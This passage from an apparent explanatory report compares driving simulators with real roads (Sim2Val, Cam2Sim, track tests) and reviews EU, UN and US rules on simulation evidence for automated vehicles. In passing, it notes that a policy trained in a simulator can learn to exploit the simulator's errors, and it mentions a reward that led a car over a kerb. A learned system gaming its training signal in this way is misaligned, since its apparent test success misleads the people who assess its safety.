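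The team also compared trajectories. They simulated four of the track runs five times each, using the timings measured on the track. After aligning the trajectories in time, they found an average difference of 0.9 to 1.4 m between track and simulation, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 m among the simulations. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not correctly model a slight uphill slope. Fremont and colleagues concluded that their simulator was accurate enough to find useful track tests but not to guarantee the real car's safety.

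Apollo was not trained in this simulator, so it could not have adapted to the simulator's errors. A policy trained there could learn to exploit those errors, and its simulated passes would then be less reliable than Apollo's.

### Nvidia's Sim2Val

A developer can also use simulation to make a road measurement more precise. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, start with n scenes that a car drove on the road and that they then rebuilt in simulation. F is a measurement on the road, such as the closest distance to another vehicle, and G is the same measurement in simulation. They add k scenes that they ran only in simulation, with results G′, and estimate the average on the road as

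$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(F_i - \beta G_i\right) + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\beta G'_j$$

where β depends mainly on how closely F and G are related. If the simulator adds 1 m to every distance, the error enters the two sums with opposite signs and cancels. The method can therefore use a biased simulator without biasing the estimate. With the best choice of β, the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{1}{n}\left(1 - \frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2\right)\mathrm{Var}(F)$$

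where ρ is the correlation between F and G. If ρ is zero, the simulator contributes nothing and the variance is the same as for the road data alone.

The team tested this with an internal simulator that rebuilds recorded scenes. For junctions, they used 138 matched scenes and 781 simulated ones. In the matched scenes, the recorded and simulated closest distances had a correlation of 0.995. Adding the simulated scenes reduced the 95% margin of error from about 2 m to 0.8 m. Reaching the same precision with road data alone would have required 807 scenes.

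Dangerous errors are possible even with a correlation of 0.995. The reported variances imply that the closest distance varied between scenes with a standard deviation of about 12 m, so the real distance typically differs by about 1.2 m from the best prediction based on the simulated one. That error is small compared with the average distance of about 10 m, but it can mean that a near miss in simulation would be a crash in reality.

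The correlation was also likely to be high because the simulator rebuilt the same scenes and the same policy drove in both. A new policy might take the car to positions that the simulator reproduces less accurately. Luo and colleagues leave the effect of changing the policy to future work. They also note that their method estimates averages, not rare, severe outcomes, and assumes a random sample of driving, whereas developers often collect the most interesting scenes.

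The correlation was far lower in their test of a four-legged robot whose policy was trained by reinforcement learning in simulation. Over 200 matched runs, simulated and real errors in following a commanded velocity had a correlation of only 0.07. A correction that also took the command into account raised it to 0.62. The original correlation may have been low because training had already removed most of the errors that the simulator could represent. A walking robot is a poor guide to cars, but the result shows that developers can't assume a high correlation for a policy trained in simulation.

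### Rebuilt scenes and companies' realism figures

*Cam2Sim* (2026) describes another simulator that rebuilds recorded drives, in this case within CARLA. A network that steers from camera images can take control of the simulated car, using either CARLA's own images or more realistic ones generated from the recording. Comparing both simulated drives with the original can show whether more realistic images bring the steering closer to that of the real drive, because the map and vehicle physics are the same in both. The network controls only the steering, so the comparison does not test braking.

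Some evaluations of these simulators focus on appearance. *RECAST* (2026) generates complete 3D vehicles from recorded images, so that they still look right when the ego vehicle approaches from a new angle. Its scene-level tests, on nine Waymo scenes with one other vehicle each, measure how realistic the images are, not whether a policy would brake at the same point in simulation as on the road.

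In their own statements, companies differ in how directly they compare simulation with real driving. Nvidia and Xiaomi compared simulated results with the behaviour of real cars, while XPeng compared only planned paths. Waymo gave no accuracy figures when it introduced its world model. Waabi, which develops self-driving trucks, calls simulator realism a new industry safety standard in the title of a 2025 post that Luo and colleagues cite.

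For a realism score to be useful as safety evidence, the company would have to state what it measured, in which scenarios and with which policy, and how many of the tests passed in simulation were unsafe on the road. A score based on the average distance between simulated and real trajectories could be very high even for a simulator that misses most crashes, because crashes make up little of the driving.

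### European Union

In the EU, an authority has to approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the conditions for the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. A manufacturer that uses simulation as evidence has to submit a "simulation handbook", which must cover:

- the simulator's assumptions and limits, and why its remaining differences from reality are acceptable for the tests
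- the data used to adjust and check the simulator
- tests of the code, and an analysis of which settings affect the results most
- comparisons with real measurements, such as speeds, detection rates or the moment when braking starts
- the uncertainty in the results
- the training and experience of the people who check and use the simulator

The authority assesses this evidence and may carry out physical tests. The regulation sets no general accuracy threshold. The manufacturer chooses one and has to justify it, so its case could rely heavily on an average correlation.

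The manufacturer may also have to add a safety margin based on the uncertainty. If errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.2 m, as in the Nvidia example, a car would need 2 m of clearance in simulation for 95% confidence that it would not touch anything on a real road. Many ordinary city manoeuvres leave less room than that, so for close encounters the manufacturer would need a more accurate simulator or real tests.

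The regulation defines a simulation toolchain as tools that support the validation of a driving system, so a simulator used only for training falls outside these requirements. A manufacturer that uses the same simulator for training and validation has to show that the simulator is suitable for testing, but does not have to show how the simulator's errors affected what the policy learned. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added requirements for automated valet parking in March 2026 and left the simulation requirements unchanged.

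### United Nations

The UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted its first regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, as reported in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale. A parallel Global Technical Regulation falls under a separate agreement that includes the United States.

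Manufacturers need an audited safety management system that covers the driving system's whole life cycle. Their test environments, including simulators, must meet credibility criteria, according to UN News (2026). Manufacturers must also monitor vehicles in service and present a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The drafts rely more on these elements than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A June proposal to amend the global version, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain.

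These simulation requirements also concern testing. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) describes the relevant part of the draft as covering the environment the manufacturer used to "qualify the safe operation" of the system. Auditors could still ask about training simulators, because the safety management system also covers development, but this is a weaker check than specifically requiring manufacturers to show how a training simulator differs from the road. A separate UN regulation on driver-assistance systems has its own principles for assessing simulators used in validation.

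UN working groups are still considering whether simulation could replace some of the physical tests in other vehicle regulations. GlobalAutoRegs lists credibility levels, uncertainty and safety margins among the unresolved issues. A reference document on AI is due in June 2027.

### United States

US manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards. These standards do not yet cover automated-driving performance, so they don't specify what evidence a developer must provide about the simulators it uses for training or testing.

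NHTSA proposed a voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles in January 2025 but withdrew it in June 2026 (Mondaq, *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). In July, the agency announced a three-year, $5 million consortium to collect data for the first performance standards (Hunton, *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework*, 2026). That month, the Transportation Department also called on Congress to require safety management systems (Mondaq, *Green Lights And Red Flags*, 2026).

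The UN's global regulation does not automatically become US law. According to NHTSA, each member country is expected to begin incorporating all or part of it, or to explain in writing why it cannot. US standards traditionally specify how a vehicle must perform, which makes requirements about a manufacturer's internal processes hard to adopt. NHTSA told Congress in a report that its research includes methods for training AI and the validation of simulation models.

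The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers, supported adopting the global regulation but called its draft simulation requirements "extremely prescriptive". It objected that the requirements cover the qualifications of individual staff and set no benchmark for how much validation is enough. It also doubted that outside testers would have the technical capacity to assess these systems across the full range of road situations.

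### Whether to extend the rules to training

The main argument for extending the rules is that a test can miss an error the policy learned in training if the training and testing simulators share that error, such as the 4 s yellow light in the earlier calculation. A thorough check of the testing simulator should find the wrong duration, but a check based on average trajectories might not.

Training can also make earlier evidence about a simulator out of date. Luo and colleagues measured their correlation with one policy driving, and it may not hold for a policy later trained in the same simulator. This is at least a reason to repeat the matched tests after retraining.

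Records of training simulators would also help investigators after incidents like those behind Waymo's school-bus recall. If companies have no duty to keep these records, investigators depend on what the company has kept and is willing to disclose.

But a training simulator does not have to be realistic to be useful. Gigaflow's policies trained with unrealistically short red lights and still stopped at longer ones, and Yan and colleagues used simplified synthetic crashes to improve a policy. Regulators who required training simulators to match the road could discourage methods that make policies safer.

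Regulators could also argue that only the finished car's behaviour matters, because good enough testing will catch dangerous driving whether it came from a simulator, human recordings or a programming mistake. An opinion article in Streetsblog makes a similar argument about software in general, that regulators need evidence of how a vehicle handles exceptional situations, not access to every line of code. The carmakers' objections to detailed process rules would apply even more strongly to rules about training, because developers change their simulators often.

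The disagreement depends largely on how independent the final tests are. If a manufacturer tests the car against enough real driving, a rule on training adds little. If most of the safety evidence comes from the simulator that trained the policy, or one with the same code, the tests may repeat the errors they are supposed to find.

A narrower rule could require manufacturers to disclose known differences between their training simulators and the road, and to test the finished policy under the real conditions in each case. A developer that trained with Gigaflow's short yellow lights, for example, would have to test the car at signals with real timing. Developers could still train in unrealistic simulators, but the rule would not cover mistakes they had not noticed, such as the reward that led Osiński and colleagues' car over the kerb.
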